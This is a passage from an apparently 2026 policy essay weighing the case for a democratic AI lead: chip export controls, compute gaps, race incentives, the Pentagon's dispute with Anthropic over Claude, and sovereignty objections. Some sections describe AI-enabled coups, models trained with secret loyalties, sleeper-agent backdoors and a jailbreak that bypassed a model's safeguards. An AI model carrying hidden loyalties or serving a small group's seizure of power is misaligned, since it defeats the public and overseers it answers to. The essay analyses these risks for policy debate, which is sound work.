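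The best reply is that reading the messages of a billion people takes a great many chips, however good the model. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that even copied or stolen models need compute before anyone can use them at scale. A chip shortage could therefore limit how much a security ministry automates, unless the ministry could outbid or outrank every other user in the country, as it probably could in China.

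### Whose rules, and whose restraint

Anthropic supports premise 3 with figures on safety practice. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models.

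The difference is large, but it is hard to attribute to the political system. It could equally reflect younger companies with less money, or the commercial choice to publish weights. American safety rules have also come largely from the companies, under competitive pressure. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez says that outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether its Astra model was safe, and that the company released it anyway. Accountable institutions had little to do with the choice to publish weights or the release of Astra.

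The premise also holds only while a developer keeps its weights secret. Once the weights are published, anybody can strip out the safeguards, as Anthropic itself points out, so the builder's political system no longer controls the model. Most Chinese companies have published their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, though Anthropic sees them moving away from this. If that shift continues, it will strengthen premise 3, since more of the world's AI will remain subject to its builder's rules.

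Premise 4 has solid support when the states being compared are very different, since V-Dem rates China's rulers as far less restrained than America's. But the leading democracy can also misuse its AI systems, and people disagree about how much the difference in restraints matters.

Some people doubt that a Chinese lead would be much worse. If AI escapes human control, it hardly matters whose laboratory it came from, and Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as the gravest danger of a race. On this view, a ruling party preoccupied with keeping power might even shut down a threatening system sooner than an elected government would. Another reason for doubt is that even in a democracy, particular office-holders would control the technology, and premise 2 applies to them as well. If AI can replace the police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order, it removes one of the checks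 that premise 4 relies on.

A defender can reply that premise 4 is comparative and requires only that elected office-holders under courts would behave better on average than a party that answers to no court. She can add that this difference matters unless loss of control is nearly certain. The claim that the party would react faster also assumes that its officials would report bad news upwards, and officials who fear their superiors often don't.

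How much worse a Chinese lead would be matters because hurrying raises the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Suppose, as an illustration, that humans have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control and a democracy has a 60 per cent chance of leading. If a democratic lead is worth 1, an autocratic lead 0.5 and losing control 0, the expected value is 0.9 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.72. If racing raises the democracy's chance of leading to 80 per cent, the value in brackets rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Racing is then worthwhile only if the chance of keeping control stays above 80 per cent, which allows up to ten points of added risk. If an autocratic lead is only slightly worse, at 0.9, the same gain justifies less than two points of added risk. People who agree on every technical fact can therefore disagree about racing because they value an autocratic lead differently.

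### Whether denial preserves a lead

Anthropic's evidence for premise 5 is mostly about hardware. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will make 4 per cent as much computing capacity as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese executives also complain about the shortage. Tencent's president has said since the November rule on rented compute that training of the company's models will slow, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, sources have told reporters that Zhipu's next flagship model may slip into 2027, and that Moonshot's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it loses all overseas computing.

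Model performance can also be read as evidence against the export controls. At the end of 2024, the most advanced AI companies were all American. In late 2026, after four years of controls, Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute, according to 80,000 Hours. On this reading, the gap narrowed while the controls were in force, so either chips matter less than advocates claim or the controls led Chinese engineers to do more with fewer chips.

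A compute gap can be expressed as a delay. If compute grows *g*-fold each year, a country with *R* times less of it is ln *R* / ln *g* years behind. If compute grew fourfold a year, for example, a sixteenfold gap would be a two-year delay, and slower growth would make it longer. The comparison is rough, because national totals don't show how much compute goes into each training run, and American companies divide theirs among many customers. But a follower that is two years behind in compute and only half a year behind in models has found other ways to keep up. ChinaTalk's analysts name several: a follower knows which methods already work, it can train its models on a leader's outputs, and it might steal weights.

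Advocates reply that nobody has tried denial properly, because China obtained much of its compute through gaps in the controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented foreign computing makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips a further fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article. ChinaTalk estimates that rented compute is about a fifth of the total, but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The reply is plausible, but it makes premise 5 hard to refute, since advocates can blame any Chinese success on a leak. The November rule offers a fairer test. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops sets back China's frontier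 compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. If the government enforces the rule and the gap between models still fails to widen, there will be good reason to doubt the premise.

The other objection, made by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and others, is that China will build its own chip industry sooner if it is cut off from American chips, and will stay dependent on them if it can buy them. Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls. China also can't become dependent on chips its government refuses, and Beijing has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which Washington was willing to sell, to push companies towards domestic chips. But Alibaba's chief executive says the new restrictions mean the company will increasingly train its models on its own subsidiary's hardware. Controls give Chinese chipmakers customers who would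 have preferred Nvidia, which probably helps them more than another subsidy would.

Rhodium Group's analysts tested the two policies separately from the success of China's chip industry in December 2026. In their transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese firms rent American compute through large American cloud companies. In the other scenario, Washington enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. Both scenarios assume that Washington closes the unregulated back doors. The figures compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

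| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows weakly | Gap in 2030 if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional access | 7 times (the peak) | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, against 6 without it | 17 times | 5 times |

In either 2030 column, strict enforcement leaves a wider gap than relaxed access, which supports premise 5. But that comparison assumes that the policy does not affect how fast China's industry grows, and the self-reliance objection is that it does. If strict controls lead to strong growth and relaxed access leads to weak growth, the right comparison is between those two cases, and the gap in 2030 is five times in both. Washington would have lost sales and goodwill and gained a wider lead only in the years before 2030. Those years may be the ones that matter to someone who expects the decisive advances to come by then.

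China's growth is therefore the main uncertainty, and so far it looks slow. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing a generation of high-bandwidth memory that its South Korean competitors first shipped in 2022, and only a fifth of its output is usable. Triolo and other analysts told Lin that Huawei's systems may partly fill the gap by 2027. Rhodium's analysts think a mix of the two scenarios is more likely than either alone, with Washington too afraid of retaliation to enforce the rules fully and Beijing still pursuing self-reliance.

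Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is for a lead in models, and this evidence doesn't support a lead that long. By the same illustrative arithmetic, even a 17-fold gap in compute equals a lead of about two years, and the current lead in models is only about a quarter as long as the current lead in compute. To get a two-year lead in models, Washington would also have to stop distillation and theft, which chip controls affect only indirectly.

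### Whether there is a race

The argument's urgency depends on China also trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. The Transformer article, whose author wrote the underlying paper with the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, gives reasons to doubt that it is. China's main AI plan, AI+, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence and concentrates on spreading applications through industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths". Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which a state-led effort would need, and China's planners compare AI with steam power and electricity. Chinese AI companies also have less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about 2 billion dollars, while Microsoft alone had put 13 billion into OpenAI.

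Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it could be self-fulfilling. If American officials act as though China were racing, Chinese officials may start racing in response. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, one participant complained that the opening line of America's AI plan, about a race for global dominance, had already undercut Chinese advocates of safety rules.

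An advocate of a democratic lead can concede much of this and still argue that China's intentions matter less than its models, which it keeps releasing about six months after the American ones, whatever its plans. When Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's most advanced public model in early 2027, the head of the Chinese laboratory Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long". And a government that only wants to spread today's AI through its economy and police can do much of what premise 2 predicts.

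That reply supports withholding chips from a government that will misuse them, but it doesn't support the other half of the policy, building as fast as possible at home, because a country that isn't racing gives others no reason to race. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The November controls came afterwards, and nobody outside Beijing can yet know whether they changed China's intentions.

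### What a lead would buy

Premise 6 is that a lead would bring safety and bargaining power. Anthropic argues that companies and governments in a close race skip precautions for fear of falling behind, so a comfortable lead leaves room for caution. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* summarises Amodei's answer to people who object that China won't wait: the US has other ways to restrain China, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei therefore backs three bills on chips. In November, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

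According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also described six weeks as "very substantial" and said the American lead over Chinese models was rarely more than six to twelve months. If China keeps moving, a six-week delay uses up between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If the lead were two years, the same delay would be trivial, and this is where premise 6 is most persuasive.

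But much of the pressure to cut corners comes from competition among American laboratories. By Amodei's own estimate, they are rarely more than a few months apart, so a two-year lead over China would leave each as close to its American competitors as before. 80,000 Hours points to OpenAI's safety framework, which since 2025 has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A national lead makes it easier for a government to limit how fast all its companies develop AI, because they can no longer object that China will overtake them, but the lead alone does not make them slow down.

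Advocates expect a rival that can't win to negotiate, but Beijing hasn't treated Amodei's September proposal as an opening to do so. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the proposal as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports the same suspicion, that American calls to slow down are a coordinated effort to stop China catching up. The proposal gives some grounds for this suspicion. A lead is leverage only if its holder would trade part of it away, and Amodei wants Washington to keep its controls while it seeks agreement on safety. China would get safer AI from the deal but no chips, whereas Aschenbrenner's version of the argument included something to offer in return.

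Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, suggests starting from what both sides stand to lose, as the American and Soviet governments did in their talks on limiting nuclear arms. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents while chip controls were in force, so controls don't rule out talks. A hotline is easy to agree to, however, so it is weak evidence about harder bargains.

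The most serious objection to premise 6 is that a lead may tempt the other side to act before the lead grows. Rendall and colleagues draw on an old idea in the study of war, that a state that expects to grow weaker has a reason to fight now. They argue that AI increases this danger because it can't be counted the way missiles can, so each side may misjudge its position. If a government fears that its rival's AI will soon find its submarines or disable its nuclear forces, it may be quicker to attack in a crisis, even if the fear is groundless. Aschenbrenner saw this danger, and his offer of a deal was partly meant to prevent "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage.

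An advocate might answer that a lead of a year or two is too small to frighten anyone into war, or that strength deters more than it provokes. The first answer is hard to combine with the strong version of premise 1, because the more decisive the lead would be, the more reason Beijing has to prevent it. The milder version implies less danger of war, but also less benefit from leading.

### Who gains from the argument

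Anthropic sells access to leading models, and the policies in its May paper would hold back the Chinese laboratories that sell cheaper ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that the company calling for a slower race was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The sale followed in November (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). The shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of Amodei's second essay, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *AI* (2026). One morning's trading proves little, and the company has also given up Chinese-owned customers and delayed its own next model.

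Others have profited more directly from the race. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after his essay. Transformer reports that it now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres, which he had urged the country to build. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while seeking Pentagon work, and won large contracts. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun a giant AI project and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

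People have used the premise that democracies should lead in AI to argue for contradictory policies. Anthropic uses it to argue for export controls and, more recently, for safety legislation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that used it to oppose a California safety bill, claiming the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, used it to argue for selling American chips widely so that the world would run on American technology. Nvidia, which calls export controls misguided, would sell more chips under that policy.

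A premise can be true even if the people arguing for it have a motive, but their motive is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it. This applies especially to premise 5, where many of the figures come from companies with something to sell. Complete independence is rare in this field. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and also financed RAND and another research centre that helped to shape the Biden administration's thinking on chips.

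## Whether a democracy's own use of AI should also be tested

The case for a democratic lead in AI assumes that an elected government will misuse the technology less than a ruling party that answers to nobody. But if AI replaces the officers, civil servants and workers who can refuse to cooperate, a country that passes a regime-type test when it gets the technology could stop being a democracy within a few years.

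### Winning the race and losing the democracy

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. These people assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, because it risks war and losing control of the AI, and because even a system that obeys its owners would threaten the democracy that built it.

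An AI system powerful enough to defeat the Chinese army could also defeat any part of the American army that objects to its instructions. Those instructions would probably come from a small group, such as one company, one project leader or one part of the security establishment. That group would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the public as the country has over its rivals, and democracy would survive only if the group allowed it. Racing makes this worse, because a racing country builds quickly and in secret, without giving the public a say in whom the system will obey. Soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would need constitutional principles that likewise override its operators' instructions. They doubt that anyone could work these out in a hurry.

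They would prefer a world led by the United States to one led by China if the United States kept its liberal and democratic character, but they doubt that it would. How much this doubt matters depends on whether racing itself makes democracy less likely to survive. Suppose again that a democratic lead is worth 1 and an autocratic lead 0.5, and that racing raises the democracy's chance of leading from 60 to 80 per cent. If democracy has a 70 per cent chance of surviving its own victory, and otherwise becomes as bad as the rival, its lead is worth 0.85. Racing then raises the expected value from 0.71 to 0.78. But if the haste and secrecy of the race cut the chance of survival to 50 per cent, the expected value of racing is 0.70, slightly worse than the 0.71 from not racing, even if racing adds nothing to the risk of war or of losing control.

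The argument fails if AI improves military power gradually, because then nobody gets a decisive advantage abroad or at home. It also doesn't count against most export controls. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing for superintelligence, so an official could accept their whole argument and still refuse to sell chips to China.

Their own remedy is an agreement between the rivals. They think one is achievable because the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* should also hold back if 10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/9.

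That calculation treats each country as a single player who dislikes every danger equally. But concentrated power harms citizens and benefits whoever holds it. A president who expected to hold that power might value winning alone at more than 10, and would then race regardless of what he thought the rival would do. The danger to democracy therefore does little to deter the people best placed to cause it.

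### How a small group could take over

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a coup might happen once AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers.

One way AI could enable a coup is by replacing troops, whose loyalty a general has to keep, with robots that a manufacturer can build to obey. If an army buys AI-controlled robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some circumstances. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

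A developer could also build systems with a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company who had replaced his engineers with AI could tell the AI to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, including any that the army later bought. Davidson and colleagues consider company leaders a greater risk of this than officials or foreign spies. Researchers have already demonstrated "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them.

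The remaining danger is that a few people keep the most capable systems to themselves. These people could use millions of copies to work on weapons, hacking and political strategy, and so seize control of robots the army already uses. Controlling a fraction of the army might be enough for a coup, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the other forces from intervening.

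All of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the evidence is mostly reasoning from scenarios. Coups have been rare in stable democracies, and Davidson and colleagues expect courts, officials and the press to scrutinise military AI. But a country's record without such AI is weak evidence about what its leaders could do with it. Davidson and colleagues also think the risk is significantly higher if one project is far ahead of the rest. That is a problem for those who want to keep democracies ahead by concentrating the work. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

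### The narrow corridor

A state can threaten liberty by being too weak as well as too strong. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply this idea to artificial general intelligence in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They argue that it could push a country towards either a "despotic Leviathan", a state that can watch and control everyone, or an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern because companies and private groups have powerful AI of their own.

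They expect the change to come partly through routine administration, with no single step that looks like a coup. Software replaces officials who could use their judgement, agencies reorganise around shared systems, and citizens' complaints and votes affect government differently from before.

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) gives a historical reason why the corridor might narrow. He reviews explanations of how modern democracies arose and finds that rulers often shared power because they needed people. They wanted mass armies, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. Industrialists wanted educated workers. Automation would weaken both needs. The history is contested, however, and institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Many European countries ended conscription after the Cold War and remained democracies. But no democracy has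 yet had to do without the bargaining power of both its soldiers and its workers.

A regime-type test mainly assesses whether society can restrain the state. On the corridor account, an official should also ask whether the state can restrain those who build AI. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic each accused the other of upsetting this balance.

### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute over the terms for military users, which allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic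 an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every AI contract. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

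The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The department's chief information officer then issued a memorandum giving its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The district court dates the memorandum 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeal court's opinion, dates it 6 March.

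The department held that the commander-in-chief, not a supplier, decides how the armed forces fight. Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael also argued in a memorandum that AI models are easy to manipulate, so Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He later said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If so, any commander would have been right to worry. Even a Lawfare analysis that found serious legal problems in the designation granted that Claude raised real questions about vendor reliability.

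Anthropic said it limited lethal autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet carry it out reliably. Its reason for limiting surveillance of Americans was mainly that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. His limit on surveillance protected only Americans, leaving out the people abroad who are most exposed to American intelligence agencies and have no vote in American elections.

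Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. It won an early ruling in California on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the department's action while it considered the case. The judges were reluctant to manage how the department obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts then reached opposite results. The appeal ruling in the table comes from National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

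| | District court, California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions or other manipulation |
| Freedom of speech | The government unlawfully punished criticism | The cause was a contract dispute, not speech |
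| Due process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the department, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The department had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and she thought the department's own behaviour contradicted this. On 4 March, two days after the date of his memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, according to news reports she cited, the National Security Agency began using another Anthropic model.

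The D.C. Circuit's majority looked at an earlier stage, when Anthropic trains the model. It held that the company could "manipulate" a product even with good intentions, since training can prevent Claude from performing some tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They said they did not dispute Judge Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute in her case. But the courts disagreed about the facts of the speech claim, as the majority saw no link between Anthropic's public criticism and its exclusion.

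Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions the government dislikes. National Law Review's lawyers think the ruling could even reach a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, complaining of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major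 cases since 2018.

### Who should set the limits

The courts decided whether the government could exclude Anthropic in this way, not whether a company should set such limits. Unlike a president, Amodei can't be voted out. If every supplier wrote its own terms, military policy would depend on the opinions of a few executives, and the next company might forbid something that most voters want. On the corridor account, a state becomes too weak this way. The fear of secret loyalties also counts against the companies, because a developer that can train a model to refuse surveillance could train another to serve its chief executive. Michael's worry about hidden "backdoors" was therefore reasonable in general, even though he produced little evidence against Anthropic.

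The comparison with soldiers doesn't help Anthropic much either, because soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and the department described the uses Anthropic refused as lawful.

But declining to sell something is different from making a rule for everyone. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and Judge Lin noted that nobody disputed the department's right to choose one. A supplier gains something like a veto only when the government has no good alternative. That is more likely when fewer companies can build the best models, and less likely if the government punishes a company for refusing, since other suppliers will notice.

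"An elected government should decide" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the executive or the legislature. Allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the matter to existing law, which Anthropic says wasn't written with AI in mind. In practice, the executive's own lawyers interpret that law until somebody sues. The objection is right that Congress should set the limits, but that doesn't mean a company must remove its own limits before Congress acts.

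### Limits in law, several holders, allied control and auditors

A statute limiting the military's use of AI would answer the objection about unelected companies and would bind every supplier. Davidson and colleagues suggest rules that would bar government AI from serving partisan interests and prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. But such a law would depend on courts to enforce it, and judges are cautious about national security. Its wording would also matter, since the difference between "subvert" and "manipulate" helped decide the dispute over Claude.

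Several independent holders of advanced AI guard against exclusive access. If the army buys from more than one provider, a single company's hidden loyalties can't spread through all the army's systems, and competitors with similar models can check one another. But a government with several suppliers can also replace any that objects. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. More holders also give rivals more places to steal weights from, and wide enough access could produce the weak state that Bullock and colleagues fear.

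Allies could share control, and they have a strong reason to want it. Davidson and colleagues think that a coup in the leading AI country could eventually give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world. Allied officials also don't owe their jobs to the American president. The American Thor missiles that Britain hosted around 1960 are a partial precedent, since they could launch only if a British and an American officer both turned a key. But the United States shared control of only some of its nuclear weapons, and it would have little reason to give allies a veto over its most capable AI. An ally's democracy may also fail, as Hungary's decline shows. Katzke and Futerman would include China as well as allies in an agreement not to build superintelligence. They expect inspectors to distinguish such a project from civilian AI, which seems optimistic because commercial companies train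 general-purpose models on the same chips they use for their other products.

Outside auditors are the main defence against secret loyalties, since a legal ban would not reveal them. Auditors would need to examine the models, the training data and the code, and Davidson and colleagues admit that detection could be very difficult if the developer is far ahead of those overseeing it. They would also have to audit the users. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so even if the department had accepted the two limits, the company could not have checked that it kept to them. The version of Claude made for government already records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't read these scores, but an inspector with a security clearance who reports to Congress could.

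A statute with such an inspector would help more than the other remedies in the near term, because it needs no foreign agreement and gives the decision to people voters can remove. It would not stop a president who controlled Congress and ignored the courts. Having several suppliers would help more against such a president, provided that he could not coerce them all.

### Hypocrisy and the soundness of the test

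Suppose the United States refuses to let a foreign police force have a surveillance system while an American agency uses a similar one. The foreign government will call this hypocrisy, and may be right. But the charge concerns American conduct, and if the system would help the foreign police track a minority, the refusal still protects the people they would watch. The charge also gives no reason to drop the test rather than apply it at home too.

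A government that excuses in its own agencies and allies what it condemns in its rivals may be using the test to hide commercial or strategic aims, and other states can reasonably expect it to judge selectively. They also have less reason to adopt the same controls, and refusing to export a system achieves little if the buyer can get one elsewhere.

The difficult case is when a government's excuse for its own use of AI would also excuse the states it refuses to supply. In the dispute with Anthropic, the department held that it needed no limits beyond the law. A foreign interior ministry could say the same about its own system, and might have a statute to support the claim. An American licensing officer who accepted this would approve nearly everything, so she has to ask who made the law and whether a court can enforce it against the government.

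That question is close to the regime-type test, and a defender of American practice can rely on it. An American company needs a licence to sell fingerprint equipment to many foreign police forces but not to one in Ohio, and the difference is fair if Ohio's courts, legislature and press prevent the abuses that the licence is meant to prevent abroad. The dispute over Claude is some evidence that such restraints still work. Its developer publicly refused the military and sued the president's administration, and a federal judge ruled that the government had broken the law. The dispute is also evidence that these restraints are under strain, because the government tried to punish the refusal with measures that went well beyond ending a contract, and the appeals court upheld part of them.

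Whether a double standard is fair therefore depends on how well the restraints at home work, which can change from year to year. A government that wants to keep using the test abroad has to keep checking them. It could start by asking its own agencies what it asks a foreign buyer: who will use the system, on whom, and who outside the agency would find out if it broke the conditions. If an agency can't answer, the government has a reason to withhold the system from that agency too, but no reason to approve the foreign sale.

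## Sovereign equality, toleration and the right to develop

Chinese officials object that states have no business grading one another at all. This objection is more basic than that of critics who accuse a government of hypocrisy and want it to apply its tests at home as well. Many developing countries make a case similar to China's, and some liberal philosophers accept part of it. The strength of the objection depends on what a supplier is refusing to provide.

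A state that restricts AI exports might refuse to supply basic services, such as translation, tutoring or software that reads X-rays. People can use these over the internet, or run them from published weights on a modest number of chips. It might also refuse to supply enough chips for a country to train its own models or run AI across its whole economy. Or it might refuse to supply a system that would let its holder dominate other states, for example by disabling their power grids and armed forces at will. As far as outsiders can tell, no state has such a system yet, although models that find and exploit software flaws are a step towards one. These categories overlap, because a country with enough chips can use them for both tutoring and building weapons.

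### Equal standing and equal supply

Sovereign equality, a principle of the United Nations Charter, means that states have the same legal standing, however rich or powerful they are. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that every state has an inalienable right to choose its political, economic and social system without interference.

Beijing applied the principle to AI in October 2023. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", and opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries. "Social system" is the usual Chinese term for the difference between socialist and capitalist states, so Beijing was rejecting the regime-type test. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025)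 repeats the commitment to sovereignty and adds practical aims, such as helping poorer countries to build data centres and train people.

The argument from sovereign equality is that states, as legal equals, must not penalise each other for their form of government, and that refusing to sell AI technology to an autocracy because it is an autocracy is such a penalty. The second claim is the weak one, because a country can have a right to develop AI without anyone else having a duty to supply it, just as a person can have a right to build a house without any builder having to take the job.

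International law supports this distinction. In the 1980s Nicaragua complained to the International Court of Justice that the United States had cut off its aid, cut its sugar quota sharply and imposed a trade embargo. In 1986 the court found that the United States had unlawfully intervened by supporting armed rebels, but it did not regard the economic measures as a breach of the rule against intervention. The judges held that a state may stop trading with another when it likes, unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it to continue. The embargo did break a friendship treaty between the two countries, so a government that wants a secure supply of chips should ask for a contract or a treaty.

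Sovereign equality is a better argument against controls that reach into third countries. When the United States requires a licence for goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology, it overrides another government's decision about its own exporters, even if that government is democratic and an ally. The United States can avoid this objection by persuading other governments to adopt the controls themselves, as the Netherlands did for chipmaking equipment, although persuasion by a much stronger ally can involve pressure.

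Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a state's rights come from its people, who have made a common life that outsiders seldom understand well enough to judge. He concluded that outsiders should presume a government fits its people, except in cases such as massacre and enslavement. On this account, sovereignty can protect dictators, but it also protects a small country that is changing its institutions at its own pace from a large one that wants to set the timetable.

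The same reasoning limits what rulers can claim. A ministry that uses imported software to track a minority isn't exercising the people's right to run their own affairs, and sovereignty exists to protect that minority too. Walzer was also writing about invasion, which needs far more justification than declining to sell cameras.

Beijing's own text contains standards that an outsider could apply. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values, and wants developers to avoid discrimination based on ethnicity or belief. A licensing officer applying only those standards would have to refuse the parts for the police platform in Xinjiang. But the ministry also wants suppliers to "strictly abide by" the laws of the country they are selling to, and governments to respect differences in one another's policies. If the buyer's law authorises the tracking,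 those principles would not permit the officer to refuse the parts on the basis of the earlier standards.

### The Shanghai organisation and Pax Silica

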